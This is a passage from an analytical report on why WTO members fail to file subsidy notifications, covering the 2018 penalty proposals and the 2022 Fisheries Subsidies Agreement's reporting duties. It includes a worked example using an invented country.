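The nearly complete reporting of 1984, under a subsidies code with weaker enforcement, fits his view, although signing that code was voluntary. The years since 2019 fit it less well. The WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019 (Hoda 2023, *WTO Reform*), so a government that loses a case can now appeal to a body that cannot hear it. If binding rulings had been keeping governments from reporting, reporting should have recovered. Instead, fewer members have caught up on their 2021 reports than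 on earlier ones. The test is imperfect because a foreign government can still impose countervailing duties without winning a WTO case.

China, the EU, the United States and Japan all report, while many of the members that send nothing are small economies whose subsidies no rival would bother to challenge. If fear explained the missing reports, the governments with the most to hide would be the ones that send nothing. Fear also does not easily explain why a government with no subsidies fails to send a one-sentence nil notification.

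Fear that reported subsidies will be challenged better explains gaps in the reports governments do send than failures to report at all, though the evidence is mixed. Export credits, which are easy to challenge, were the type most often missing from China's reports, but Germany also left out dozens of harmless forestry programmes.

### Too few officials

Hoda was a deputy director-general of the WTO from 1995 to 1999, when the Secretariat was already asking delegations why reports were missing. One representative replied that their country had two officials in Geneva to deal with all the international organisations there, and two more in the capital. Hoda concludes that such governments know the rules well enough but have nobody to collect the information from other agencies.

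His figures for the 35 least-developed members are consistent with this. Twenty-two had sent no subsidy report for any of the four cycles from 2015 to 2021, and 29 had never used a procedure set up in 2012 for reporting limits on the quantity of imports and exports. He finds the record of the top 50 or so trading nations "reasonably satisfactory", and calls the subsidy reporting of the large economies in the G20 splendid apart from South Africa's. This assessment is generous, because he does not take punctuality or content into account, and India, Russia and Indonesia had also reported no subsidies for 2021 by May 2023.

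Poorer countries report less, as the statistical studies also found, but some governments that send nothing are not poor. The WTO's list of 33 governments invited to a workshop on subsidy notifications in November 2026 includes Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Developing countries outside the least-developed group are on the list only if they have sent no subsidy notification for at least the last four cycles. These four states could easily afford a few more officials, so they must have other reasons. Egypt, which has a large civil service, is on the list under the same criterion.

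Uganda is also on the list, although it sends more than 200 notices a year on product and food standards. As a least-developed country, it was listed because it had not reported for 2025, which does not prove that it has gone years without reporting. Its case shows that a government can be among the most active users of one notification system and still miss a deadline in another.

Small size alone does not explain missing reports either. Hoda writes that almost all members of Caricom, the Caribbean community, have a good record on subsidy reports. But five of them (Belize, Grenada, Jamaica, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines) are on the 2026 list, so they had missed at least the last two of the four cycles he counted. His description must apply mainly to the other members.

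### Help on offer, and who takes it

The November workshop was the first of three phases over about six months. After three days in Geneva, officials would draft their reports at home with online help from the Secretariat. The third phase, another in-person meeting, would depend on the budget and on how many drafts they produced.

By 30 October, only nine of the 33 invited members had said they would take part, which the Committee's chair called disappointing, according to the WTO's summary of that day's meeting. Each member could send at most two officials, so those nine could fill no more than 18 of the course's 30 places. Even full attendance would have left out about 60 of the 93 members that had not reported for 2025. These members were not invited, for example because they had missed fewer than four cycles or had attended in 2023 or 2024.

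The low uptake could mean that governments do not want to report, but the conditions may also have put some off. Each government had to nominate four officials from its capital for two places. All four had to be directly involved in preparing subsidy notifications, and the Secretariat could interview them and their supervisors. These conditions were hardest to meet for the members that most needed the course. The government with two officials in its capital for all international organisations, for example, could not have met them.

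The chair also offered help outside the workshop and said he would ask delegations why their reports were late. Their answers could be useful if he publishes them by type of country, because workshop attendance alone does not show whether a government is overworked or uninterested.

He announced a webinar for early 2027 on using AI tools to prepare notifications, where members would compare experiences. Such tools could search budget laws for likely subsidies, sort the details under the form's ten items and translate the result, which is much of the work a small office struggles with. They would help least where governments do not publish their spending, and officials would still have to approve every entry. If the tools prove cheap and reliable, lack of staff will be a less convincing reason for not notifying.

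### Scattered responsibility and unclear rules

Many ministries and levels of government can grant subsidies. According to Hoda, developing countries have told the WTO that coordinating the agencies involved is one of their main difficulties and that staff turnover makes coordination harder.

Poor coordination between levels of government is unlikely to be the main reason reports are missing. If it were, federations would fail to report most often, but the United States, Canada, Germany and Australia all send reports, while small, centrally governed states such as Kuwait and Grenada do not. Poor coordination is more likely to make a report incomplete. It may explain why China long omitted local programmes, but not why Germany omitted federal programmes that its federal government had already published.

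Uncertainty about what counts as a subsidy should also lead to faulty reports more than missing ones. An official who is unsure about a tax credit can report it anyway, because under Article 25.7, reporting a measure is not an admission that it is a subsidy.

Uncertainty may still explain some missing nil notifications. To send one, an official has to be fairly confident that no ministry runs a specific subsidy. If a country offers tax holidays to foreign investors and nobody has checked whether these are specific, the official may be safer sending nothing than signing a statement that could be false.

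Governments could reduce this uncertainty by discussing doubtful cases together. The SCM Committee can create expert groups for this, but Rubini found that it had done so only twice, both times in 1995. More recently, seven members, including the United States, Japan and Canada, have suggested an informal technical discussion group.

### No penalty and little reward

Failing to report has practically no legal consequences, because members do not litigate over a missing report alone. This is true for every member, so it cannot explain why some report and others do not. Members also send thousands of notices on product standards each year without any threat of punishment.

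Members differ more in what they gain from reporting than in the penalties they face for not reporting. A large exporter that wants others to disclose their subsidies has a reason to keep a good reporting record itself. A small economy gains little from reporting. Hoda points out that its policies hardly affect other members, and that its share of trade is too small to justify employing many people to follow other members' policies. Low reward and scarce staff together explain non-reporting by small, poor members better than either does alone. For the Gulf states, low reward is a more plausible explanation than scarce staff.

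None of this explains why reporting has declined in the past decade, since penalties were no stronger before and help for poor countries has continued. CSIS's *Transparency at the WTO* attributes the falling rate to new members, because the number of countries complying had remained stable. But the WTO has gained only two members since mid-2016, so new members cannot explain the fall since then. Reports on state trading enterprises began to decline at about the same time, which suggests a wider loss of interest in WTO reporting. Some governments may also have stopped reporting because they noticed how many others had, though nobody has tested this.

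### The penalties proposed in 2018

In October 2017, the United States proposed a draft decision to penalise members that fail to report, but the ministerial conference that followed in Buenos Aires did not adopt it. The United States submitted a new version on 1 November 2018 with Argentina, Costa Rica, the EU and Japan as co-sponsors, and Taiwan and Australia soon joined them. The new version covered farming and twelve other sets of rules on trade in goods, including the SCM Agreement.

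The sponsors borrowed the idea from the WTO's rules for members that have not paid their contributions. The South Centre reprints both texts in *Notification and Transparency Issues in the WTO*. The table compares them with a softer version of the proposal that CSIS described in 2020.

| Measure | Unpaid contributions | Missing notifications, 2018 | Missing notifications, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
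| Barred from chairing WTO bodies | After one year | After one year | First stage |
| Other members may ignore its questions when they undergo a trade policy review | No | After one year | First stage |
| Extra payment to the WTO | No | After one year; 5% of its contribution suggested | First stage; money reserved for help with notifications |
| Official label | "Inactive Member" after three years | "Inactive Member" after two years | "Member with a notification delay", second stage |
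| Speaks after all other members | No | After two years | Second stage |
| Loses access to documents | Deliveries stop after one year, website access after two | No | No |
| Loses most training and assistance | After three years | No | No |

Suppose Arvenia is a developing country that pays the WTO 100,000 francs a year and did not send its report by 30 June 2025. From mid-2026, its ambassador could not chair a committee, and Arvenia would become liable for a supplement of 5,000 francs. From mid-2027, it would also speak last in meetings and be labelled "inactive". The supplement is tiny compared with a shipyard grant of 60 million crowns, so the pressure to report would come mainly from embarrassment and lost influence in meetings.

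Arvenia could avoid all the proposed penalties by telling the WTO what help it needed to complete its notifications. The penalties were therefore aimed at developing countries that neither reported nor asked for help, and at rich countries, which could not use this exemption. All 93 members that had not filed a 2025 report by October 2026 were past the one-year mark and would have been liable unless exempt.

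Read literally, the proposal would also have applied to its main sponsor, the United States. It covered any earlier notification still missing, and in 2018 the United States had not answered the yearly questionnaire on import licences for 2001–2005 or 2007. It also required notifications to be "complete". In its subsidy report of March 2018, the United States had left out the mandatory assessment of trade effects for major farm programmes, saying that these effects were difficult to determine.

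### The case for penalties

IELP Blog's *New Proposal to Strengthen WTO Notification Requirements*, on an April 2019 revision, makes the best argument for the proposal, which is that nobody would have to litigate because lateness could be judged from the date alone. WTO panels took 18 months on average instead of the intended nine. A complainant that won would get only an order to report in future, and any retaliation would be limited to the trade it had lost because of the missing report, a loss that is very hard to prove.

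The same article compares the plan to the compliance systems of environmental treaties, which are based on the assumption that some governments break rules by accident or for lack of means. The exemption applied the same assumption. An overworked government could easily ask for help, so one that stayed silent would probably be unwilling to report. At present the submission rate does not distinguish overworked governments from unwilling ones.

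Because the exemption was easy to obtain, an unwilling government could have kept it by asking for help each year and doing little with it. The 2020 version therefore limited the exemption to one year for members that received assistance. The penalties would probably have raised the submission rate more than they improved the information. A government under pressure could send a nil notification or a very short report, and the text gave nobody the authority to judge whether it was complete. Germany reported only about an eighth of its subsidies by value for 2006 and would have escaped any penalty based on submission dates.

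### The case against them

Developing countries replied that most members missed deadlines because they lacked staff, which a penalty would not fix. The South Centre doubted that training would solve the problem either, because a workshop teaches officials how to write a report but does not add staff. The 1996 report of a WTO working group records suggestions to give developing countries simpler forms and longer deadlines, but the group itself recommended a special programme of technical assistance.

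The South Centre also objected that the benefits would be one-sided, because rich countries use notifications to question poor ones in committee and poor countries lack the staff to do the same. The committee's October 2024 agenda partly supports this. Rich members sent all 26 sets of questions it lists, although some went to other rich members. A poor country might reasonably object to risking penalties for failing to supply information that mostly benefits wealthier rivals.

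Its evidence of selective concern is also strong. Members must report new laws that significantly affect the services trade they have opened to foreigners. Between 1995 and early 2018 Albania sent 122 such notices and the United States two, yet the first American draft on notifications did not cover services. That draft came less than three weeks after four African cotton producers asked, in October 2017, for detailed reporting of cotton support in farm programmes that the WTO treats as causing little or no distortion, such as those of the United States and the EU. The sponsors of the penalty proposal would not take up the cotton producers' request.

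The South Centre also argued, less convincingly, that members in arrears would suffer twice, because they would lose the assistance they needed to escape the penalties. Under the 2018 text, a developing country could escape the penalties just by stating what assistance it required, whether or not it received any.

India, Cuba and the African Group put forward a rival proposal. As CSIS describes it, least-developed countries would face no penalties, and developing countries would get longer deadlines, simpler forms and more help. Members would not start counter-notifications, and the Secretariat would not write notifications on its own. The WTO would therefore have depended entirely on each government for information about its subsidies, and the plan offered no way of dealing with a government that could report but chose not to.

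Hoda suggests that countries with small economies or administrations should have to report only once every five years or once per trade policy review. Other members would lose little information. The submission rate would rise even if no more reports were submitted, because fewer would be due. The Gulf states should not qualify if eligibility depends on administrative capacity.

### Agreement fails without the penalties

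The sponsors dropped the punitive measures in stages. The ninth revision removed the last of them, a change members welcomed, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *WTO members praise revamped U.S. transparency proposal*. By July 2022, more than a third of WTO members backed the text, including Brazil, Mexico and Thailand.

India, and Cameroon on behalf of the African Group, nevertheless objected that month that the text could create new obligations. Inside U.S. Trade's *As U.S.-led transparency proposal falters, backers lament WTO reform prospects* (2022) relies on an unnamed Geneva official for its account of the meeting. The American ambassador asked for examples of such obligations, and Canada suspected that some of the misunderstandings were deliberate. India and its allies were promoting their own text, which ruled out additional notification duties and called on developed countries to "lead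 by example".

Hoda writes that by the twelfth revision, the sponsors had also stopped encouraging counter-notifications and agreed to look at simpler forms. Two disputes remained. The text still required every trade policy review to examine the member's notification record in a standard way, which some developing countries distrusted. India and China also wanted the planned working group to cover services and intellectual property, where they thought rich countries had more to disclose. The sponsors offered only to consider this later.

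The WTO decides by consensus, so even a few determined opponents could block the text. Removing the penalties gave them less to fear, but they still had no reason to support it. The text mainly offered a working group, more attention to their missing reports and a promise to consider simpler forms, while the subjects they cared about had to wait. Hoda thinks the original threat of punishment may have delayed agreement by several years. In November 2023 he thought members might be about to approve the working group, but three years later they were still discussing notifications as part of a much larger reform.

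One modest proposal in the 2018 draft, that WTO bodies assess compliance every year, survived elsewhere. In November 2026, the WTO's Goods Council ordered a yearly analysis of notifications. This can embarrass a member that does not report, but it carries no penalties.

Under another WTO procedure, one member can report another's limits on imports or exports, and the accused government has two months to comment. If it does not, it faces no penalty, but the Secretariat enters the claim in the WTO's database. If a similar rule had covered subsidies, the American list of 198 Chinese measures in 2011 would have become part of the public record unless China had answered it. The rule has not led governments to report many more of their own limits, since only 32 members had sent such reports by April 2017. For subsidies, it would fill gaps in the record more than it would raise the submission rate,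 and only where another member had done the research.

### Notification in the reform talks since Yaoundé

WTO ministers spent a day on reform at their March 2026 meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, but reached no meaningful outcome, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). In June the WTO appointed ambassadors to lead talks on four broad subjects. Notification comes under "level playing field" issues, along with subsidies and other complaints about unfair competition.

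This subject is so broad that it could delay agreement on notification. Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, quotes the ambassador in charge as saying that the issues raised touched "nearly every major subject" of the past three decades. He warned that without a clearer scope, the talks could turn into a new general negotiating round. For many developing countries, fairness means correcting old imbalances in farming and tariffs. A trade envoy told Third World Network that the African Group fears the phrase "level playing field" could be a "Trojan horse" for further restrictions on developing countries.

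In October 2026 members discussed papers from Australia and Paraguay under this heading, and Secretariat staff gave a presentation on notifications about trade in goods. A WTO summary (2026) mentions continued talks on transparency, notifications and compliance, but no decision. In August the ambassadors leading the talks had described them as a discussion, not yet a negotiation.

Members have planned another general session for 9 December 2026 and hope for some result at their next ministerial conference, in 2028. Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) quotes an expert who found the October reports "soul destroying reading". New rules are therefore unlikely before the next subsidy reports fall due on 30 June 2027. Members could act sooner on measures that need no new rules, such as help with drafting.

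### Protecting reported subsidies from challenge

Rubini suggests changing the incentives to report. Members could give reported subsidies some protection from formal disputes, or treat unreported ones more harshly. He calls this difficult and does not work out the details, although the two options would have quite different effects.

Full protection for reported subsidies would do too much harm. If Arvenia could make its shipyard grant immune by reporting it, foreign shipbuilders would know exactly what was harming them but could do nothing about it at the WTO. A government could even protect a prohibited export subsidy by reporting it. By contrast, the protection that once applied to certain research, regional and environmental programmes covered only types of subsidy that members had agreed to tolerate.

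A narrower version might protect a reported subsidy from WTO disputes for two years, or stop a complainant from using the report as evidence. This would be safer but would remove little of the risk. A rival could usually find the same programme in a budget or company accounts, and could still impose countervailing duties under its own law. Protection from WTO disputes is also worth less while a losing government can block a ruling by appealing.

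Harsher treatment of unreported subsidies looks more promising. Rubini mentions legal presumptions, which shift the burden of proof. A country that challenged Arvenia's shipyard grant might have to prove only that the grant existed and that Arvenia had not reported it. Arvenia would then have to show that the grant was not specific or did no harm.

The penalty would then depend on how much the subsidy matters to other members. A poor country whose small programmes nobody challenges would lose nothing by missing a deadline, so the capacity objection would be weaker. A large subsidiser would have a reason to report the programmes most open to challenge, which fear of disputes encourages it to omit. A panel would also decide whether an entry was detailed enough to count as a report, a decision the 2018 proposal did not assign to anyone.

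The presumption would do little to raise the submission rate, since most of the members that do not report have no subsidies that others would challenge. It might also tempt governments to report everything under very broad headings, as China often does, unless panels insisted on detail. Members would have to adopt the presumption by consensus, and it would have little force until they restored a working system of appeals.

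## Reporting under the Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies

In 2022, WTO members adopted the Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies (the Fisheries Agreement), which bans some fishing subsidies and requires governments to report more about fishing subsidies than the SCM Agreement does. It has been in force since 15 September 2025 and binds only the members that have accepted it. Members have not agreed on stricter reporting for subsidies in general.

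The Agreement's text, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol amending the Marrakesh Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (2023), contains three bans. Governments may not subsidise vessels or operators engaged in illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing. They may not subsidise fishing of overfished stocks, unless the subsidy or other measures serve to rebuild the stock. They may not subsidise fishing on the high seas where no regional fisheries body is responsible. The Agreement covers only specific subsidies for catching wild fish at sea, so it excludes fish farming and inland fishing. Until 15 September 2027, developing countries' subsidies for fishing in their own waters are exempt from action under the first two bans. The Jakarta Post's *What the WTO's deal to curb fisheries subsidies means* (2025) points out that the Agreement covers only a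 fraction of the estimated $22 billion a year in harmful fishing subsidies. The Agreement leaves fuel subsidies, the most common harmful kind, largely untouched.

### What Article 8 requires

Article 8 contains the reporting duties. Some require members to add information to their regular subsidy reports under the SCM Agreement, and others require separate notifications to a new Committee on Fisheries Subsidies, which is open to every WTO member.

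| Paragraph | What a member must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1(a) | The type of fishing that each subsidy supports | With the regular subsidy report |
| 8.1(b) | "To the extent possible": stock status, conservation measures, fleet capacity, vessels and catch | With the regular subsidy report |
| 8.2 | Vessels and operators that it has itself found to be engaged in IUU fishing | Every year |
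| 8.3 | Its measures to carry out the Agreement, including the bans | 15 September 2026, then any changes promptly |
| 8.4 | Its fisheries regime, with the relevant laws and procedures | 15 September 2026, then any changes promptly |
| 8.6 | The regional fisheries bodies it belongs to, with their rules, stock information and IUU lists | 15 September 2025, then any changes promptly |

The type of fishing is the only extra detail a government must always add to its subsidy report. The items in Article 8.1(b) are more informative but less binding. For stock status, a government should say whether the fish are overfished, maximally sustainably fished or underfished, and give the reference points it used (the benchmarks scientists use to judge a stock). It should also say whether another member shares the stock or a regional body manages it. For each subsidy, it should give the names and identification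 numbers of the vessels that benefit, and the catch by species.

The Agreement does not define "to the extent possible". Unlike Article 25.4 of the SCM Agreement, Article 8 does not require a government to explain why it left an item out. If the entry for stock status is blank, a reader may not be able to tell whether no one has assessed the stock or the government chose not to report its status.

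Least-developed countries may supply the extra information every four years, as may other developing countries that catch no more than 0.8% of the world's marine fish. If the world catch is about 80 million tonnes a year, the limit is about 640,000 tonnes. Both groups must still submit the ordinary subsidy report every two years.

An empty yearly IUU list is ambiguous in the same way as a nil notification. Under a footnote to the Agreement, members do not have to investigate IUU fishing or reach a finding about it, so an empty list may come from a government whose fleet obeys the law or from one that never inspects its boats. But other members can compare the list with other findings, a check the SCM Agreement does not provide. A coastal state that catches a foreign vessel must notify the Committee, and regional bodies keep their own lists.

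The descriptions under 8.3 and 8.4 should be the easiest to supply, because a government writes each one once and then reports only changes. For its fisheries regime and the regional bodies, it can send a link to an up-to-date official web page. This saves work for a small ministry, but a page can change or disappear without anyone in Geneva noticing.

### A fuel rebate in the report

Suppose that Arvenia, the invented country with the shipyard grant, also refunds fuel tax to its large trawlers. The refund is 0.40 crowns a litre, and in 2026 the trawlers claimed it on 60 million litres, which cost the state 24 million crowns. The refund is a subsidy because the state gives up tax it would normally collect, and it is specific because only trawler owners can claim it. On the ordinary ten-question form, Arvenia would give the rate, the total, the legal basis and the kind of recipient. The next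 table shows what Article 8.1 adds.

| Extra item | Arvenia's entry | Who holds the information |
|---|---|---|
| Type of fishing (compulsory) | Bottom trawling for cod and haddock | Fisheries ministry, from licences |
| Stock status | Cod overfished, at 60% of the target level; haddock maximally sustainably fished; both shared with a neighbour | Marine research institute |
| Conservation measures | Yearly quotas, a minimum mesh size, and a closed season on the spawning grounds | Fisheries ministry |
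| Fleet capacity | 80 trawlers, 32,000 gross tonnes in all | Ship registry |
| Vessels that benefit | 80 names and identification numbers | Tax authority for the claims, ship registry for the numbers |
| Catch | 48,000 tonnes of cod and 12,000 tonnes of haddock | Fisheries inspectorate, from logbooks |

These entries give a foreign official information that the ordinary form would not. She can work out that the rebate is worth 300,000 crowns per trawler and 400 crowns per tonne of fish, and that 80% of the catch comes from an overfished stock. She can also check whether each vessel is on an IUU list.

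The trade ministry needs data from five offices to complete the extra entries, whereas the ordinary report on this rebate would have involved only the tax authority and the fisheries ministry. The vessel entry is the hardest, because someone has to match tax claims with registry numbers, and the tax authority may refuse to hand over the claims. Under Article 8.8, members need not provide confidential information, so a country whose law keeps tax claims secret could leave out the names.

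The entry on stock status also creates a legal risk. By writing "overfished", Arvenia would admit the main fact a rival needs in order to prove that the rebate is illegal under Article 4. Its defence would be that the quotas and the closed season are meant to rebuild the cod. A government with a real rebuilding plan therefore has a reason to fill in the conservation entry, while one without a plan has a reason to leave both entries blank.

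Under Article 4.2, a stock counts as overfished only if the coastal state in whose waters the fishing takes place, or the responsible regional body, recognises it as overfished. If neither assesses the stock, the ban on subsidies for fishing overfished stocks does not apply. For stocks whose status is unknown, Article 5.3 requires governments only to take "special care" and exercise "due restraint" when granting subsidies. A government that wants to keep subsidising fishing may therefore have a reason not to assess its stocks.

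Arvenia could also avoid having to report the rebate by opening it to every diesel user. The rebate would then probably not be specific, although the trawlers would receive the same amount.

India's fisheries ministry says the Agreement does not cover subsidies for fuel, gear, ice or boatbuilding, according to IANS's *India's WTO fisheries ratification a pragmatic step* (2026). The ministry is right that the Agreement does not ban fuel subsidies as such, but a specific fuel subsidy for boats that fish an overfished stock is still open to challenge. Article 8.1 also applies to every fishing subsidy that belongs in the regular report, whether or not it is banned.

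### The first year of filings

Twelve members had filed at least one notification by 1 May 2026. By 29 October, six weeks after the deadline for the one-time descriptions, the Committee had received 78 notifications from 28 members, according to the WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026). The Committee reviewed 34 notifications from 20 members that day.

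Calculating a filing rate from the 28 members requires the number of members the Agreement binds. Outlook Business' *India joins WTO fisheries subsidies pact, becomes 123rd member to ratify* (2026) reports that India became the 123rd member to accept it on 20 July 2026. That figure counts the European Union as 27 because, under a footnote to the protocol, the EU's single acceptance counts once for each of its member states. WTTL's *EU Adopts WTO Fisheries Agreement* also reports this rule.

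The 20 members whose notifications the Committee reviewed include the European Union as a single member and none of its member states. The count of 28 filers presumably follows the same practice. The 123 is counted differently, so dividing 28 by 123 would not give an accurate share of members that have filed.

| How the EU counts | Members that had filed | Acceptances | Filing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
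| Once among filers, 27 times among acceptances | 28 | 123 | 23% (misleading) |
| Once in both | 28 | 97 | 29% |
| 27 times in both | 54 | 123 | 44% |

The 29% is the better guide to how many separate administrations have done the work. Counted in the same way, the rate for the 2025 subsidy reports was about 33%. The two rates therefore look similar, though the fisheries deadline had passed only six weeks earlier and the subsidy deadline sixteen months earlier. Fisheries filing is also still increasing. By May, 12 members had filed, which on the same basis was about 13% of those bound at the time, given the 119 acceptances that the WTO (2026) counted in April for a United Nations report on the oceans.

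Some members may not have been late, because the text sets the deadline at one year from the Agreement's entry into force and does not specify whether a country that joins afterwards gets a year of its own. If late joiners do not get their own year, India had eight weeks to report. About a dozen members have accepted since the Agreement took effect, and leaving them out would raise the rate from 29% to at most 33%.

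On the other hand, the rate counts a member as having filed even if it has sent only one document. Most members must submit at least four: an IUU list, a description of their measures, a description of their fisheries regime and a notification about regional bodies. With the EU counted once, that makes about 390 documents, and the WTO has received 78, or a fifth. The true share is somewhat higher because members that belong to no regional body don't have to submit the last of these.

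The reviewed notifications were mostly of the easier kinds:

| Type of notification | Number reviewed | From |
|---|---|---|
| Regional fisheries bodies | 17 | Australia, Canada, Chile, China, Costa Rica, the EU, Hong Kong, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, Tonga, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United States |
| IUU lists | 11 | Albania, Canada, Chile, China, Costa Rica, Hong Kong, Macao, New Zealand, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom |
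| Implementing measures | 3 | Albania, Costa Rica and Switzerland |
| Fisheries regimes | 3 | Albania, Costa Rica and Switzerland |

Half of the 34 documents concern regional bodies. Members can meet this reporting duty with a web link, and it fell due on the day the Agreement took effect. Only Costa Rica, whose delegate chairs the Committee, and landlocked Switzerland appear under all four headings. None of the largest fishing powers appears under the headings for measures or regimes, so the review did not cover how China, the EU, Japan or the United States enforces the bans. Their descriptions may be among the 44 notifications still awaiting review, many of which probably arrived around the September deadline.

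None of the 34 contains the subsidy details listed in Article 8.1. The last regular subsidy reports were due in June 2025, before the Agreement took effect, and the next are due on 30 June 2027. The first year therefore shows how readily members describe their laws and memberships, but not whether they will name the boats they subsidise. Judging by subsidy reports in general, those details will be harder to obtain than anything members have sent so far.

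### Complaints about the burden

South Centre's *Reeling Towards Termination* (2025) contends that notification burdens and sustainability tests legitimise continued payments by the major subsidisers, while imposing disproportionate obligations on developing countries with limited means of monitoring their fisheries. A rich country can use stock surveys and electronic logbooks to document its conservation measures and continue subsidising, but a poor country without a survey ship cannot make the same case, even for the same fish.

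This objection is stronger against the bans than against the reporting rules. Members must report the demanding items only as far as possible, and the smallest fishing states must do so half as often. Many poorer governments also report on fisheries already. According to the WTO, its environmental database recorded 272 notified measures affecting fisheries in 2023–2024, up from 60 in 2009–2010, and developing countries submitted nearly half of those recorded over the whole period. However, the database counts environment-related measures under many agreements, and a notice about an import licence takes far less work than a table of stocks and vessels.

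The relief is poorly designed for large developing countries. India catches far more than 0.8% of the world's fish, so it must supply the extra information every two years, like the EU or Japan. Yet it has to collect that information for a great many small boats. If a state government subsidises engines for thousands of them, India must name each one, as far as possible.

Indian officials say the difficulty lies in preparation. In September 2026, two months after India joined, a government-backed trade law centre held a webinar on implementing the Agreement. According to IANS's *Experts deliberate on WTO fisheries subsidies pact, implementation challenges* (2026), the webinar stressed the need for reliable fisheries data, stronger monitoring and reporting systems, coordination between institutions and enough technical capacity. Arvenia would need roughly the same things for its fuel rebate.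 India accepted the duties anyway, which suggests that it considers the burden manageable or expects the phrase "to the extent possible" to lighten it.

Indonesia, the world's second largest fishing nation, has not accepted the Agreement and so has no duties under Article 8. Its best-known objection, reported in Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026), is that the talks on further fishing rules violate the United Nations law of the sea. Training and grants will not resolve this objection because it concerns jurisdiction. Indonesia must still file the ordinary subsidy report, which has to include its fishing subsidies but not stock status or vessel names.

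Forty-two members, a quarter of the WTO, remain outside the Agreement, and they land almost 20% of the world's sea catch. India was the 123rd to accept, and counting the EU itself as well as its 27 states brings the total to 124 of the 166 members. The SCM Agreement binds every member, so none can avoid its reporting duty by staying out. But a government that expects the fisheries duties to be awkward can choose not to join, so the members that have joined are probably more willing to report than the rest.

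### Money for members that join

Article 7 of the Fisheries Agreement set up a voluntary fund, known as the Fish Fund, to help developing countries apply the rules. According to the WTO's account of the October meeting, the fund had approved 43 grants worth about $5.1 million since the Agreement took effect, and 41 developing countries had benefited.

Only countries that have accepted the Agreement can apply for Fish Fund grants. ABS News Service's *WTO Opens Second Call for Fish Fund Grants* (2026) describes grants of up to $50,000 to assess a country's needs and up to $300,000 to carry out particular provisions. The average grant so far is about $119,000. That could pay for a vessel database or for several officials' salaries in a poor country, but not for regular surveys of fish stocks.

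The fund has attracted more interest than the November 2026 workshop on ordinary subsidy reports, for which few of the invited members had signed up. Unlike a workshop, the fund gives countries money for projects they apply for themselves. It can also support general fisheries management, which a government may want anyway, with the reports as a by-product.

The fund's grants are tied to joining and applying the Agreement, and a country can receive one without first filing a notification. Eight of the members that had filed by late October are rich and would not receive grants (Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States). At most 20 of the 41 beneficiaries can therefore have filed anything, so more than half had missed the September deadline or thought it did not yet apply to them. Many projects are less than a year old, and their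 results may appear in later filings. If the fund paid the last part of each grant only after receiving the outstanding notifications, governments would have a direct reason to send them.

The money may not last, because all contributions are voluntary. Eighteen members had contributed about $20 million by spring 2026, and the grants have used roughly a quarter of it. Zhao (2025), in *Promoting sustainable fishing*, lists unpredictable financing, administrative and technical barriers to access, and vague rules on who gets priority among the fund's likely problems. The timetable already partly supports the worry about predictability. The WTO said it aimed for at least two calls for proposals each calendar year, but it seems to have opened only one in 2026, in February, and expects the next in 2027.

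Training has continued alongside the grants. The WTO's *Workshop on Fisheries Subsidies for LDC Members* (2026), planned for June, was for officials who work on ratification, fisheries subsidies, fisheries management or notifications. Bringing them together is sensible because the trade official who signs a fisheries report usually depends on colleagues in another ministry for its contents.

### The FAO and other outside data

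The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) gives the Committee information that does not depend on subsidy reports. The Fisheries Agreement requires the Committee to keep in close contact with the FAO, and members have granted it observer status. The FAO offers expertise in fisheries data, stock assessment, illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing, and monitoring (FAO, 2026). It first reported to the Committee in October 2026.

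The latest published FAO figures, rather than a government's own description of its fleet, determine which developing countries fall under the 0.8% limit on share of global marine catch and can therefore report every four years. Delegates can also use FAO reviews of fish stocks to question an entry in a notification. If a member left the status of its cod blank and the FAO had published an assessment of the same stock, it would be hard for the member to defend a claim that providing the information was not possible.

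The FAO is a less independent check on catches, because it builds its statistics largely on what governments send it. A ministry that under-reports its catch to the FAO can give the WTO the same wrong figure, so comparing the two would not reveal the error. The FAO also does not audit subsidies. The WTO's page *Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies* links to an OECD database of government support to fishing, but the database covers a limited group of countries and does not follow the WTO definition of a subsidy.

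Under Article 8.5, only a member may report a missing notification, though an observer can inform the Committee. If FAO staff noticed that a country's IUU list left out a vessel that a regional body had listed, another member would still have to raise it.

### Old weaknesses in the new rules

The largest weakness is that Article 8.1 attaches the subsidy details to the regular report. This avoids a second form and can make the entries more useful, but it does not increase their number. A member that sends no regular report also provides no stock status, vessel names or catch data, and 93 members had not sent one for 2025. Even a member that does report can avoid the extra questions by leaving out a fishing programme, as Germany did with most of its own in 2006.

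When a government does comply, outside researchers can check the names of subsidised vessels against registries, IUU lists and satellite tracks. They can also use the reported catch and stock status to judge which subsidies do the most damage. The Fisheries Committee must examine this information at least every two years, so people who know the fishery may ask about an entry that trade officials in the SCM Committee passed over.

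The rules on questions about notifications have hardly improved. Answers must now be in writing but still have no deadline in days, so governments can delay as they do under the SCM Agreement. In a small change, a government may take a missing notification to the Committee without first raising it with the country concerned. Members still have to investigate for themselves, since the Secretariat's new tasks are clerical, such as keeping a list of the regional bodies.

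The Agreement also has no penalty for failing to notify. Complaints about banned subsidies can use the faster dispute procedure that the SCM Agreement reserves for prohibited subsidies, but complaints about missing notifications have to use the ordinary one.

Some of the problems arise only because the system is new. At the end of October 2026, after the deadline for the one-time descriptions had passed, the Committee was still considering draft templates for notifications and procedures for reviewing them. Members had to guess how much detail to give, so their first filings may be hard to compare. The Committee next meets in April and October 2027, and subsidy reports are due in June. If it agrees on the templates in April, governments will have about two months to apply them.

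Negotiators have considered a stronger incentive to notify in the follow-on rules on overfishing. *Examining key steps in Fish 2 negotiations* (Tipping and Irschlinger, 2026) describes an early draft that would have let developing countries use their exemptions only if they had notified their subsidies. The draft set stricter terms for a first tier of members, which would have needed an "immediate" notification with details such as fleet capacity. Other members could have shown in their regular notifications that their fishing was sustainable.

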